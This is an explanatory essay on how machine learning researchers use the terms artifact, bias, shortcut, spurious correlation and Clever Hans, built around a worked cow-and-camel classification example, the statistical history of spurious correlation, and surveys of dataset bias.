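# Artifact, Bias, Shortcut, Spurious Correlation and Clever Hans: What the Words Mean and How They Are Confused

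## Background: datasets, features, decision rules and one worked example

A machine learning model can score well on a test for a reason its makers did not intend. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize hospital systems, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could predict pneumonia reasonably well by combining the hospital's identity with its pneumonia rate. Researchers have five common names for findings of this kind: artifact, bias, shortcut, spurious correlation and Clever Hans (named after a horse). The choice depends largely on the researcher's field, and many authors use several of the names interchangeably. But the names differ in meaning, and some can refer to either the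 data or the model.

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, trained networks to recognize melanoma on a set of skin photographs in which rulers tend to appear beside malignant lesions. In one subsection on what a network had learned, they call the ruler an artifact, a bias and a shortcut. "Bias" is the hardest of these terms to pin down because they use it for flaws in how people put the dataset together, for individual photographs ("biased samples"), for the trained network, and, in the phrase "bias model", for a pattern inside the network that corresponds to the ruler. A reader who learns only that the team found a bias cannot tell whether it is in the photographs or in the network.

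Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, call the research landscape "terminologically fractured" and observe that researchers mostly cite work from their own community. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, find that authors often use the terms informally and without precise definitions. *An Investigation of LLMs' Inefficacy in Understanding Converse Relations* (2023), a study of language models, states in an appendix that the terms may differ in nuance but share the idea that models might exploit patterns nobody intended. The terms do share that idea, but it has several parts (a pattern, a model, the model's use of the pattern, somebody's intention), and some can be present without the others. The definitions and numerical example below show how.

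### Datasets, features and rules

A dataset is a collection of examples. In the tasks discussed here, each example has an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and a label, the recorded answer for that input. A feature, or cue, is any property of an input that a model could use to predict the label, such as a grassy background in a photograph or the word "not" in a sentence. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model to make its outputs agree with the labels as often as possible.

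Training produces a decision rule, the mapping from inputs to outputs that the trained model carries out. Many rules can fit the same training data. Bell and Wang (2026) write in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that there are infinitely many, and that developers have only limited control over which one the algorithm finds. The people who set the task usually have one way of solving it in mind, the intended solution, but they can rarely write it down, which is largely why they use machine learning.

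Researchers usually shuffle their data and set some aside to test the model. These test examples are new to the model but come from the same distribution as the training data, so this is called an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test. An o.o.d. ("out-of-distribution") test uses examples from a different distribution, such as one where a cue no longer correlates with the label.

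Geirhos and colleagues show why the difference matters with a toy problem, distinguishing pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In their training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A classifier could solve this in at least three ways, by shape, by counting white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. A small network trained on these images did very well on an i.i.d. test, but its accuracy dropped to chance when the positions changed, because it had learned to use position. People expected it to use shape, but nothing in the training data favored that rule.

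### Cows and camels

The best-known illustration in this literature involves cows and camels, and its origin is sometimes misreported. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran three photographs of cows, and none of camels, through a commercial image tagger. It labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with confidence 0.99. For cows on a beach, its top five labels did not include "cow", and the closest was "mammal". Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, added camels in what they called a thought experiment, about a network that learns to label green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". Later papers have presented the thought experiment as a result. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) says that Beery and colleagues trained such a network, and *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease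 through Speech* (2024) says that Arjovsky and colleagues did.

This version is also imaginary, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. The dataset has 1,000 photographs, 500 of cows and 500 of camels. Of the cows, 450 stand on grass and 50 on sand. Of the camels, 450 stand on sand and 50 on grass. In each of these four groups, the animal's shape is clear in 80% of the images and hidden by distance or fog in the other 20%. Three decision rules could be used to classify the photographs.

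- Rule B uses only the background: grass means "cow", sand means "camel".
- Rule S uses only the shape, and guesses at random when the shape is unclear.
- Rule M uses the shape, and falls back on the background when the shape is unclear.

Rule B is right on the 900 animals that stand on their species' usual background, so it scores 90%. Rule S is right on all 800 clear images and, on average, half of the 200 unclear ones, which also makes 900. Rule M is right on the 800 clear images and 90% of the unclear ones, or 180, for a total of 980. The table adds two o.o.d. tests, one with half of each species on each background and one with the original proportions reversed.

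| Rule | Feature used | This data (90% on usual background) | Balanced (50%) | Reversed (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Background | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| S | Shape | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| M | Shape, then background | 98% | 90% | 82% |

If *p* is the share of animals on their usual background, then B scores *p*, S scores 0.9 whatever *p* is, and M scores 0.8 + 0.2*p*. B and S have the same expected score on an i.i.d. test, although they have nothing in common. M uses the background and is still the best of the three on this test. It scores at least as well as S unless *p* falls below one half, which would mean that the association between animal and background had reversed. On a balanced test, M scores eight points lower than on the i.i.d. test, which makes it level with S.

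Each rule's accuracy on a given kind of image is the same in every column, and the columns differ only because the mix of images differs. On animals in their usual place, B and M are always right and S is right 90% of the time. On animals in the unusual place, B is always wrong, S is right 90% of the time and M 80%. One i.i.d. test image in ten shows an animal in its unusual place, so an i.i.d. test can separate B from S here if someone splits the images by background instead of reading only the average. Geirhos and colleagues write that i.i.d. data cannot tell such rules apart, which is right for their stars and moons, where position always matched the label. It would also be right for B and M if every cow stood on grass and every camel on sand, because both rules would then score 100% on i.i.d. images.

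### Five kinds of claim

In this example, "the background is a problem" could mean at least five things. The classification below is this report's own, not an established one, and the five words from the opening do not match its categories one to one.

An association claim holds that a feature and a label go together in a particular dataset. Here it is a matter of counting: 90% of the images with grass carry the label "cow", against 50% of images overall. There are finer measures. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, score pairs of objects by normalized pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

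NPMI(*x*, *y*) = log[ *p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*)) ] / (−log *p*(*x*, *y*))

The score runs from −1 (never together) through 0 (independent) to 1 (always together). With the numbers above, "cow" and grass score about 0.74, and "cow" and sand about −0.54. The calculation doesn't involve a model. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour et al., 2021) points out that a model may or may not exploit a pattern in its dataset. Training on the same photographs could produce either B or S.

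An origin claim concerns how the association arose, which the counts don't show. Cows may really spend 90% of their time on grass, or photographers may like cows in meadows. Steinmann and colleagues call the first case world-induced and the second sampling-induced. Arjovsky and colleagues attribute the green pastures to selection bias in how the pictures were taken, while Geirhos and colleagues treat grazing cows on grassland as a natural relationship. If the association comes from the world, a new set of photographs will probably show it too, and rule B will keep working for a while, but if it comes from one group of photographers, it may disappear with the next group.

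To claim that a particular trained model relies on a feature is to claim that changing the feature, with the rest of the input fixed, changes the model's outputs. Suppose an editor swaps the backgrounds in all 1,000 photographs, grass for sand and sand for grass, and leaves the animals unchanged. Rule B changes its answer on every image, rule M on the 200 unclear ones, and rule S on none (if its random guesses stay fixed). Reliance therefore comes in degrees. Tests on real models are often less direct. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) summarizes work by Haynes and colleagues, who covered the lungs in chest X-rays and found that certain models classified COVID-19 just as well as before. This is good evidence that those models did not need the lungs, but it does not identify what they used instead.

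A transfer claim is the claim that a rule using the feature loses accuracy on some other distribution, and it is incomplete without naming that distribution. For example, "Rule M fails when the background changes" is false for the balanced test if S is the standard, but true for the reversed test. Beery and colleagues specified cameras at new locations as the other distribution. In their main experiment, which used images from twenty automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest, classification error rose from 19.06% to 41.04% at the new locations.

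Such a drop does not prove that a model relies on the background. When Beery and colleagues cropped the images to the animal, which removes most of the scenery, error still rose from 8.14% to 19.56% at new locations. The gap was about half as many percentage points as with the full images, but it was larger in proportion. Scenery may well explain part of the drop, but lighting and camera type also differ between locations. There is a similar disagreement about CounterAnimals, a set of photographs of 45 animals on common and uncommon backgrounds, such as polar bears on grass. CLIP, a widely used model trained on pairs of images and captions, does markedly worse on the uncommon ones. *SwordBench* (2026) treats the drop as a sign that CLIP relies partly on the background, while *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that background cues cannot be the sole cause.

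The worked example shows how both could be based on the same numbers. If the shape were clear in only 60% of the new photographs, rule S would fall from 90% to 80% accuracy without using the background. A drop is therefore compatible with reliance on the background and also with harder pictures. Across five families of current vision models, Gairola and colleagues found gaps of 5 to 11 percentage points between objects in typical and atypical contexts. They supplemented their real photographs with generated scenes so that they could control what else was in the picture. Gaps of that size look more like rule M than rule B, whose accuracy would have fallen much further, though the comparison is loose because their scores are not all plain accuracies.

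Finally, a legitimacy claim is the judgement that the feature, or the way a model uses it, is not an acceptable basis for solving the task. This judgement depends on the task. Steinmann and colleagues use the example of telling landbirds from waterbirds, and note that if the aim were to sort the birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's appearance the unwanted one. The judgement would then be reversed, even with the same photographs and the same rule.

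Even with the task fixed, people object to features on different grounds. Bell and Wang surveyed machine learning papers and found four objections, namely that a feature is irrelevant to the task, that it does not carry over to new data, that a human would not use it, or that its use does harm. Rule M does poorly on the first, since a meadow is not part of a cow. It carries over to new data as long as most cows are still on grass. Humans also use context, and according to Geirhos and colleagues they recognize objects faster in expected surroundings, but missing context impairs them much less than it impairs networks. Mislabeling a camel probably harms no one, but the same kind of rule applied to tumors could do harm.

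## Spurious correlation in statistics and in machine learning

Statisticians used the phrase "spurious correlation" long before machine learning researchers did, and the two groups use it to object to different things. The statistician Karl Pearson introduced the term in 1897 in a paper on ratios of body measurements. Biologists often describe a body part by dividing one measurement by another, such as the breadth of a skull by its length. Pearson noticed that two such ratios will correlate if they share a denominator, even if the underlying measurements are unrelated.

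### Correlations that mislead about causes

The statistician Udny Yule illustrates this with bones in his textbook, *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics*. Suppose someone measures three bones from each of many skeletons and then shuffles the measurements, so that every group of three is random. If they divide each of the first two measurements in a group by the third, the two ratios will still correlate, probably at close to 0.5.

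The reason is that when the third bone happens to be 5% longer than average, both ratios come out about 5% low. Let the three measurements *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ be independent, and let *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃ be their coefficients of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). If the variation is small, the percentage deviation of *x*₁/*x*₃ is roughly the deviation of *x*₁ minus that of *x*₃, and the same goes for *x*₂/*x*₃. The two ratios have only the *x*₃ term in common, so the covariance of these deviations is *v*₃², and their variances are *v*₁² + *v*₃² and *v*₂² + *v*₃². The correlation is therefore approximately

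*r* = *v*₃² / √[(*v*₁² + *v*₃²)(*v*₂² + *v*₃²)]

If all three measurements have the same coefficient of variation, *v*, this is *v*² / (2*v*²), or 0.5. An exercise in the same textbook uses Pearson's data on skulls, with coefficients of variation of 3.89% for breadth, 3.50% for height and 3.24% for length. The formula gives a correlation of about 0.43 between breadth/length and height/length when the measurements are combined at random.

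This correlation would appear again in another thousand random groups, so it isn't an accident of a small sample. Anyone who knew one ratio could use it to predict the other and explain about a quarter of its variance (0.5²). But a correlation above zero isn't enough to show that the two bones grow together, because shuffled bones would produce one too.

Yule (1926) examined a different case, pairs of quantities that change over time, and called the misleading results "nonsense-correlations". In one of his examples, the Church of England's share of all marriages and the standardized death rate, measured yearly from 1866 to 1911, have a correlation of more than 0.9. This is highly significant by the ordinary test, but church weddings presumably did not cause the deaths.

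The test goes wrong because it treats the 46 years as 46 independent observations. Slow-moving series have similar values in neighboring years, so the period contains much less independent evidence. For example, two smooth waves a quarter of a cycle apart have zero correlation over a full cycle, but a correlation of about −0.92 over one quarter of the cycle and about +0.92 over the next. Someone who saw only one of these quarters would find a strong relationship. Yule's correlation is real within the period, and one could use the marriages to estimate the death rate quite accurately for those years. But unlike Pearson's ratios, the two series are not linked by arithmetic, so there is no reason to expect the relationship to last.

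Herbert Simon set out the causal reading of the term in a 1954 paper, *Spurious Correlation: A Causal Interpretation*. Suppose X and Y correlate, but the correlation vanishes once a statistician holds a third variable, Z, constant. For linear relationships this happens when the correlation between X and Y equals the product of their correlations with Z. If Z affects both X and Y, and each correlates with Z at 0.9, they will correlate with each other at 0.81 although neither affects the other. But the same numbers would result if X affected Z and Z affected Y, and then the correlation would reflect a real causal path from X to Y. Drought reduces harvests by drying out the soil, so it causes bad harvests even if the correlation disappears among fields with equally dry soil. Choosing between the two interpretations requires an assumption about causes that the correlations don't supply.

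Bell and Wang illustrate the statistical sense with the moon. Its phase affects both the tidal range and the brightness of the night, so the tides correlate with the brightness, although changing the tide would not make the night any brighter. They call this correlation spurious but say a model could still use it to predict tides reasonably well. They also call a correlation between moon phase and air quality spurious, but it comes from sampling error and a new sample corrects it. So a correlation that is spurious in the statistical sense may or may not be useful for prediction. Aldrich (1995), in *Correlations Genuine and Spurious in Pearson and Yule*, describes the cases that Pearson and Yule examined as ones where the inference from the correlation was unsatisfactory. The usual complaint in statistics is still that somebody has drawn a faulty conclusion from numbers that do correlate.

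### What machine learning researchers mean

A classifier that labels grassy photographs "cow" makes predictions, not causal claims, and a non-causal correlation may be perfectly good for prediction. If machine learning researchers kept to the statistical meaning, "spurious" would often not be a criticism. In practice, they speak of "spurious features", such as the background of a photograph, as though spuriousness were a property of one variable. In the statistical sense, a single variable can't be spurious, because the term describes a correlation between variables.

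Bell and Wang studied what researchers mean by "spurious correlation". They searched Semantic Scholar for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and found 713 papers that had at least one citation and a freely available PDF. They drew 200 of these at random and removed low-quality preprints and papers on other subjects, such as "shortcut connections" in neural networks. They added 16 frequently cited works from the bibliographies to the remaining 49. They each coded these 65 papers independently, then compared their interpretations and refined a shared codebook. In a second round, they screened the other 513 papers with a research assistant and applied the codebook to the 222 relevant ones, for a total of 287.

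The papers mostly relied on the four objections described earlier, which Bell and Wang call pragmatic frames, and very few gave a causal definition. The table states each frame as a standard that a correlation must meet.

| Frame | A correlation is acceptable if it... | Papers (of 287) |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | holds on unseen data | 126 (44%) |
| Relevance | is relevant to the task | 104 (36%) |
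| Harmfulness | is not socially or ethically harmful | 80 (28%) |
| Human-likeness | is one that a human would use for the task | 53 (18%) |
| Causal definition | is causal | 12 (4%) |

The small number in the last row is the most striking result, because it means the textbook definition of the term has almost no role in this literature. The other numbers need more care. A paper could receive several codes, and the five counts add up to 375, or about 1.3 per paper. Bell and Wang also marked some papers as having no definition, so the average among the rest is somewhat higher. The totals don't show which frames occur together. The coded papers also often left the term loosely defined and mentioned one of these concerns only to explain why the problem matters. So the 126 papers in the first row don't all define a spurious correlation as one that fails to generalize.

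Bell and Wang searched for "shortcut" along with the two "spurious" phrases and pooled the results, so their counts don't show whether people judge shortcuts and spurious correlations by different standards. Papers that describe the same kind of failure only as an artifact, a dataset bias or a Clever Hans effect would have entered the sample only through the bibliographies. Language researchers often prefer "artifact", so the survey probably underrepresents them. I.i.d. and o.o.d. tests are also easier to publish than judgments about harm, which may be partly why generalizability ranks first. The survey is good evidence that all four standards are widely used, but weaker evidence about their ranking.

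### The four frames, with examples

Singla and Feizi, whose paper Bell and Wang discuss, found that flowers often appear in photographs of insects in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images. They considered the flowers spurious because a flower is not part of an insect. This is the relevance frame, and Bell and Wang object that "relevant" is undefined here. Their counterexample is an ImageNet photograph of a person posing with a fish they have caught, labeled "tench" after the fish. Each ImageNet photograph has one label from a list of 1,000, which includes "scuba diver" and "sturgeon" but neither "angler" nor "person". With that list, only the fish's pixels are relevant. If someone added "angler" to the list and gave the photograph that label, the person would become relevant even though the photograph had not changed. Bell and Wang conclude that relevance comes from a researcher's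 view of the task and not from anything in the image.

Under the generalizability frame, a correlation is spurious if it holds in the training data but fails later. Bell and Wang point out that researchers rarely specify where it has to hold. Some possible distributions reverse any given correlation, so requiring it to hold on all of them would make every correlation spurious. Requiring it to hold only under "natural" changes in the data is still vague. New photographs from another city or another continent could both count as natural, and a correlation might survive the first change but not the second. Likewise, a transfer claim is incomplete until somebody names the other distribution.

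Geirhos and colleagues use human-likeness as a standard when they argue that a rule based only on texture, such as an animal's fur, misses what people mean by recognizing an object. Applying this standard requires knowing how people see, and Bell and Wang cite evidence that some findings about visual perception differ substantially between societies. The standard also conflicts with what many developers want. Someone who builds a system to diagnose disease better than doctors do can't reasonably object that it uses cues doctors overlook.

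Amazon's tool for screening job applicants is a typical example of the harmfulness frame. It learned from résumés that came mostly from men and ranked women's résumés lower. Bell and Wang's other examples are less straightforward. In CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities, 95% of the images of blond people show women, and models that learn to classify hair color tend to use gender as a cue. Researchers call the correlation spurious because gender is a sensitive attribute, although Bell and Wang think it is unlikely to do significant harm. Toxicity detectors can do harm by relying on a correlation that Bell and Wang call "nonspurious". Abusive posts often mention minority groups, so a detector that learns this will also flag harmless mentions of them. Bell and Wang use the term because the correlation is real and stable, so even in a section about judging spuriousness by harm, they seem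 to find it hard to avoid the older meaning.

They conclude that whether a correlation is spurious usually depends on the intent or expectations of a developer or user, and only rarely on a property of the data. Developers train a model, discover that it doesn't do what they had in mind, and call the correlation that caused the mismatch spurious.

I think this is right about relevance, but too strong as a description of the most common frame. Somebody has to decide which distribution matters, and that choice depends on what they want the model for. But once they have decided, whether the correlation holds there is an empirical question, and the answer may unpleasantly surprise the developer. The same is true of harm. People can disagree about which groups a toxicity detector must not penalize, but once they settle that, the rate of false alarms for each group is a fact.

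### Can a spurious feature be "non-predictive"?

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) try to define the term formally in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*. They begin with the statistical meaning, but their definition does not involve causation. In their setup, every training example has an input *x*, a label *y* and a spurious attribute *a*, such as the background, that is "non-predictive" of *y*. A spurious correlation is the association between *y* and *a* in the training set, where the same attribute also occurs with other labels. Each combination of a label and an attribute forms a group.

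The cow and camel photographs have four such groups, and grass occurs with both labels, as the definition requires. But "non-predictive" does not fit. If grass were non-predictive in this dataset, cows would make up the same share of the photographs with grass as of those without it, and there would be no association to call spurious. Ye and colleagues clearly know this, because they explain a few paragraphs later that training leads a model to prioritize *a* when it correlates strongly with the label and is easy to learn.

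The definition could be repaired in several ways, depending on what "non-predictive" means. The term could mean that the attribute doesn't determine the label, since grass occurs with both animals. But the same is true of almost any single feature, including a brown coat, so nearly everything would be spurious. (Some language researchers accept a version of this conclusion and regard every correlation between a label and a single feature as spurious.) The term could also mean that the attribute stops predicting the label when the distribution changes. Grass becomes useless in the balanced test, but in the reversed test it is as informative as before and predicts the other animal. Or the term could mean that the attribute isn't part of what makes something a cow, which is the relevance frame again.

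The abstract of *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the survey, supports the last two readings at once. Like the 2024 abstract, it describes the features as "non-essential" and explains that people call them spurious because they tend to change when real-world data distributions shift. Being non-essential and being unstable are separate conditions. A non-essential feature can be very stable, as in Bell and Wang's example of the tides and the brightness of the night. An essential feature can become unreliable, since long grass might, for instance, hide the legs of every cow in next year's photographs.

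*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, by Steinmann and colleagues, raises another objection. It argues that a spurious correlation can have a coefficient of one, and that a correlation's strength should have no bearing on whether it is spurious. The 2024 definition excludes this case because it requires the attribute to occur with more than one label. If all 500 cows stood on grass and all 500 camels on sand, grass would occur with only one label, so the correlation would not count as spurious. Yet a model is most likely to go wrong in this case, because no photograph in the training set would contradict the background rule, just as none contradicted the position rule in the stars and moons example.

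The objection seems decisive to me as a point about the word. It would be strange if a correlation of 0.99 were spurious and became legitimate when somebody deleted the last few exceptions. But there is a practical reason for the narrower definition. Steinmann and colleagues trace it to research on group robustness, which tries to improve a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. One method, for example, trains the model to minimize its loss on that group instead of its average loss. This method needs some photographs of cows on sand and camels on grass. When the correlation is perfect, both groups are empty, and someone has to collect new photographs or bring in outside knowledge about which feature to use. The 2024 definition covers roughly the cases these methods can treat, which are only some of the cases in which a feature is spurious.

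### Is the grass spurious?

In the cow and camel example, the answer depends on the frame, and sometimes on details that the frame leaves open.

Under the causal definition, the correlation between cows and grass looks spurious, because painting a meadow behind a camel doesn't turn it into a cow. But Bell and Wang describe a common test for causation, whether changing one variable also changes the other, and a correlation can pass it in either direction. If cows stand on grass because they eat it, then replacing a herd of cows with camels would eventually change the background too. The animal would be a cause of the scenery, and a classifier that uses grass would be inferring a cause from its effect, as doctors do with symptoms. If cows stand on grass in these pictures only because photographers like meadows, the correlation is spurious. Whether it counts as spurious under this definition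 therefore depends on what one claims about its origin. Other definitions are based on causal graphs, or on correlations that stay the same across several environments.

Under the relevance frame, the background is spurious however it got into the pictures. This holds for both the background rule and the mixed rule, whether 60% or 100% of the cows stand on grass.

Under the generalizability frame, whether the background is a spurious cue depends on the new photographs. Suppose that 80% of the animals in them stand on their usual background, down from 90%. The background still helps, since the mixed rule would score 96%, compared with 90% for the shape rule. If "generalizes" means that the cue still helps, the background is not spurious. But Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when they don't expect it to hold in the future in the same way as in the past, and by that stricter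 standard a fall from 90% to 80% could be enough to make it spurious. With a balanced set of photographs, the background is spurious by both standards.

Of the two rules that use the background, the mixed rule is closer to human judgment. A person who sees an indistinct shape in a foggy meadow would probably guess "cow", as the mixed rule does, but wouldn't call a clearly visible camel a cow because it was standing on grass. By this standard, using the background is acceptable, but using only the background is not. The shape rule, which ignores the meadow and guesses at random in fog, is arguably less human-like than the mixed rule.

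Harm depends on what the classifier is used for. Suppose a government uses it to count livestock and pays owners for each camel it finds. Of the 50 camels on grass, the background rule would miss all of them, the mixed rule 10 and the shape rule about 5. The mixed rule is the most accurate overall, but the shape rule is better for owners who keep their camels on grass. If those owners are already a poor minority, an official could reasonably call the background a spurious cue solely because using it reduces their payments, even though it makes the total count more accurate.

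## Bias: what is wrong with a dataset, and the word's other meanings

In computer vision, "dataset bias" usually refers to a problem with a whole collection of images, whereas "spurious correlation" refers to a problem with one feature. The best-known statement of this sense of dataset bias is *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011), which argued that a computer vision dataset is supposed to represent the visual world and that the popular ones represented it badly.

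### Naming the dataset

Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to name which of twelve well-known datasets an image came from, using 1,000 training images from each. On new images, the best version was right 39% of the time, against 8% by chance, and it was still improving as they added data. They also picked the three images from each dataset that the classifier separated most clearly from the other datasets, and asked colleagues to match them to the datasets. Most colleagues got more than 75% right.

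Part of this reflects the datasets' different purposes, since some contain city streets and others landscapes. So Torralba and Efros repeated the test using only cars cropped from the images in five datasets. The classifier identified the correct dataset 61% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. One dataset favored side views, another had many racing cars, and in a third, small objects often hid part of the car.

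The second experiment, cross-dataset testing, trained a separate "car" classifier on each of six datasets and tested each one on all six. The score was average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks images with a car above images without one (100 is perfect). Classifiers averaged 53.4 on the dataset they were trained on and 27.5 on the other five. Two small, easy datasets, Caltech-101 and MSRC, account for almost three-quarters of this drop. When only the other four are compared with each other, the average still falls from 38.7 to 22.6.

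The methods and most of the datasets behind these numbers are long out of date, but the effect persists. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a modern network to identify which of three huge web collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp, an image came from. It was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for chance and an average of 45.4% for twenty machine learning researchers. They also found that models tested on one collection always did worse if they had been pretrained on a different collection rather than the same one.

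Torralba and Efros suggested four causes.

- Selection bias: the collectors prefer certain kinds of image, such as street scenes or whatever a keyword search returns.
- Capture bias: photographers tend to take pictures of an object in similar ways. When they searched Google for "mug", almost all the mugs had the handle on the right.
- Category or label bias: people draw the boundaries between categories differently, so one labeler writes "grass" and another "lawn".
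- Negative set bias: the images *without* the object are a poor sample of the rest of the world.

The last is the least obvious. To test it, they kept each dataset's own cars but drew the images without cars (the negative set) from all six datasets. Average precision for car detection fell by 16% to 20% on three of the datasets, presumably because the classifiers mistook unfamiliar things for cars. A similar problem could arise with boats, because nearly every photograph of a boat contains water. A classifier can find boats by finding water unless the negative set includes plenty of rivers and lakes without boats.

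They admitted that there is "little sense" in a bias-free representation until someone specifies the observer and the task, because a person and a bird wandering around the same place perceive different visual worlds. They chose the task of detecting common objects in places where people typically go. Even then, nobody can measure the bias directly, because comparing a dataset with the real world requires representing the world with another dataset, which might be biased too.

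### A signature and a cue

Torralba and Efros's account of bias combines two properties that can occur separately. A dataset can have a recognizable signature, which lets a classifier identify the dataset an image came from. A feature can also predict the label within a dataset, as water predicts boats.

A dataset can have a signature without a cue. Suppose two teams each photograph 500 cows and 500 camels, with half of each species on grass and half on sand, and one team's camera gives every picture a slight yellow tint. You can tell the two collections apart by the tint, but neither the tint nor the background helps to classify the animals, because within each collection both species have the same tint and the same mix of backgrounds.

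A cue can exist without a signature. In the worked example, 90% of the animals in the 1,000 photographs stand on their usual background. If we split these photographs at random into two piles, the piles differ only by chance, so nobody could learn to tell which pile a new photograph came from. But in both piles, grass predicts "cow" about 90% of the time.

In a similar experiment, Liu and He split images from YFCC at random into three "pseudo-datasets" and trained a network to tell them apart. The network could memorize the training images if there were few enough, but its accuracy on new images was about 33%, which is chance. They call the three sets "truly unbiased". That is right if it means unbiased relative to one another, but each set would still inherit any correlation between objects and backgrounds in YFCC.

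A signature is also a poor guide to how well a model will transfer. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues, 2015) studied ETH80 and MSRCORID, two object datasets that a classifier can tell apart with almost no confusion. Using features from a neural network, a car classifier trained on ETH80 scored an average precision of 93.5 on MSRCORID, and one trained on MSRCORID scored 95.8 on ETH80. For cows, the scores were 4.1 and 9.3. Part of this failure came from the negative set, the images without cows. When those images came from the training dataset, the score on ETH80 rose from 9.3 to 51.5, but the score on MSRCORID barely changed.

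Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that the signatures of modern datasets consist largely of image resolution. Typical image sizes differ between YFCC, CC and DataComp, and resizing the images to a common size leaves faint traces. To test this, they generated textures with no content and fed them to networks trained to identify which dataset an image came from. The networks assigned 75% to 83% of the 100-pixel textures to DataComp, where that size is common, and about half of the 640-pixel ones to CC. Liu and He had tried to rule out such low-level traces by adding noise, blurring the images and reducing their resolution, but Saleknia and Sabokrou think the traces of resizing survived.

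They instead grouped the images by content, using features from DINOv2 (a network that learns from images without labels), and checked whether the groups matched the datasets. The match was 46.95%, where chance would give 33.33%, and they conclude that the datasets differ much less in content than the earlier results suggested. The evidence about resolution is convincing, but the grouping could understate the differences that remain. A simple classifier trained on the same features, with the dataset names as labels, scored 66.91%. Grouping also mainly picks up the largest differences, so if the two teams above had photographed their animals from different angles, it might well separate cows from camels and miss the angles.

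### Other things that researchers call bias

Liu and He warn against confusing their sense of bias with social bias. They point out that a dataset of indoor furniture is mostly free of social bias but represents the world very badly. At least three further senses are in common use.

In statistics, bias is a property of an estimator, a method for calculating an unknown quantity from data. It is the difference between the method's average result over many samples and the true value. For example, averaging the squared deviations from the sample mean underestimates the variance, by 20% on average with samples of five. This happens even if the samples are random, so the bias comes from the method rather than the data.

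Inductive bias is whatever leads a learning method to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, trace this use to a 1980 paper by Tom Mitchell and explain why learning is impossible without inductive bias. Most of the functions that fit a dataset perfectly only memorize it, so a method has to narrow the choice in advance. Linear regression, for example, considers only linear functions. The strength of a learner's inductive bias does not determine its statistical bias. An appendix to *How to Shift Bias* shows that a learner with the strongest possible inductive bias has no statistical bias if its preference is correct, and the maximum if it is wrong.

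"Bias" can also mean a network's preference for some cues over others, as in "simplicity bias" or "texture bias". The background rule and the shape rule fit the cow and camel photographs equally well, so the photographs alone can't explain why training would produce one rather than the other. If the network tends to pick up the background because green and beige are easier to learn than outlines, that tendency comes from the network and its training. It is an inductive bias that nobody chose. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* adds that models also tend toward the unwanted cue when the relevant features are noisier.

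Social bias is the sense most people know from the news. *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2023) defines it as disproportionate weight for or against a thing, person or group, usually in a way that people consider unfair. An example is a loan system that approves men more readily than equally creditworthy women. The same survey calls inductive bias a form of "model statistical bias", which mixes two of the senses above. *Debiasing Methods for Fairer Neural Models in Vision and Language Research* (2022) mentions that the word also refers to certain adjustable parameters in a neural network.

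These senses may share a general definition. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) cites a suggestion by the philosophers David Danks and Alex London that bias is deviation from a standard. It prefers a narrower definition, based on work by Thomas Kelly, in which bias is the violation of a symmetry that matters in the context. A biased coin violates the symmetry between heads and tails, so calling something biased need not express disapproval. Under either definition, a claim of bias is incomplete without a stated standard. The table gives a plausible standard for each sense.

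| Sense | What has the bias | What it departs from |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset bias | A collection of examples | The part of the world it should represent |
| Estimator bias | A method of calculation | The true value |
| Inductive bias | A learning method | Indifference between rules that fit the data |
| Preference for a cue | A network and its training | Equal use of equally predictive cues |
| Social bias | A dataset, a model or its use | Fair treatment of people |

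### How researchers use the word in practice

Even researchers who study only social bias often leave out the standard. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, read 146 papers on social bias in language technology. They excluded papers on other senses of the word, such as inductive bias and "hypothesis-only bias", a name for one kind of annotation artifact. Of the 146 papers, 16% gave only a vague motivation or none, and 32% had no apparent ethical motivation and often focused on accuracy instead. Researchers had used "racial bias" both for a system that rates tweets in African-American English as more offensive and for the distance between names and unpleasant words in a model's internal representation of language. The two could harm different people in different ways.

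The papers' remedies often did not match their motivations. Thirty papers cited allocational harms as a motivation, where a system distributes things like jobs or credit unfairly, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Many authors instead studied stereotypes in word representations and speculated that these would eventually affect tasks such as résumé screening. Blodgett and colleagues recommend that authors state which behaviors are harmful, in what way, to whom and why.

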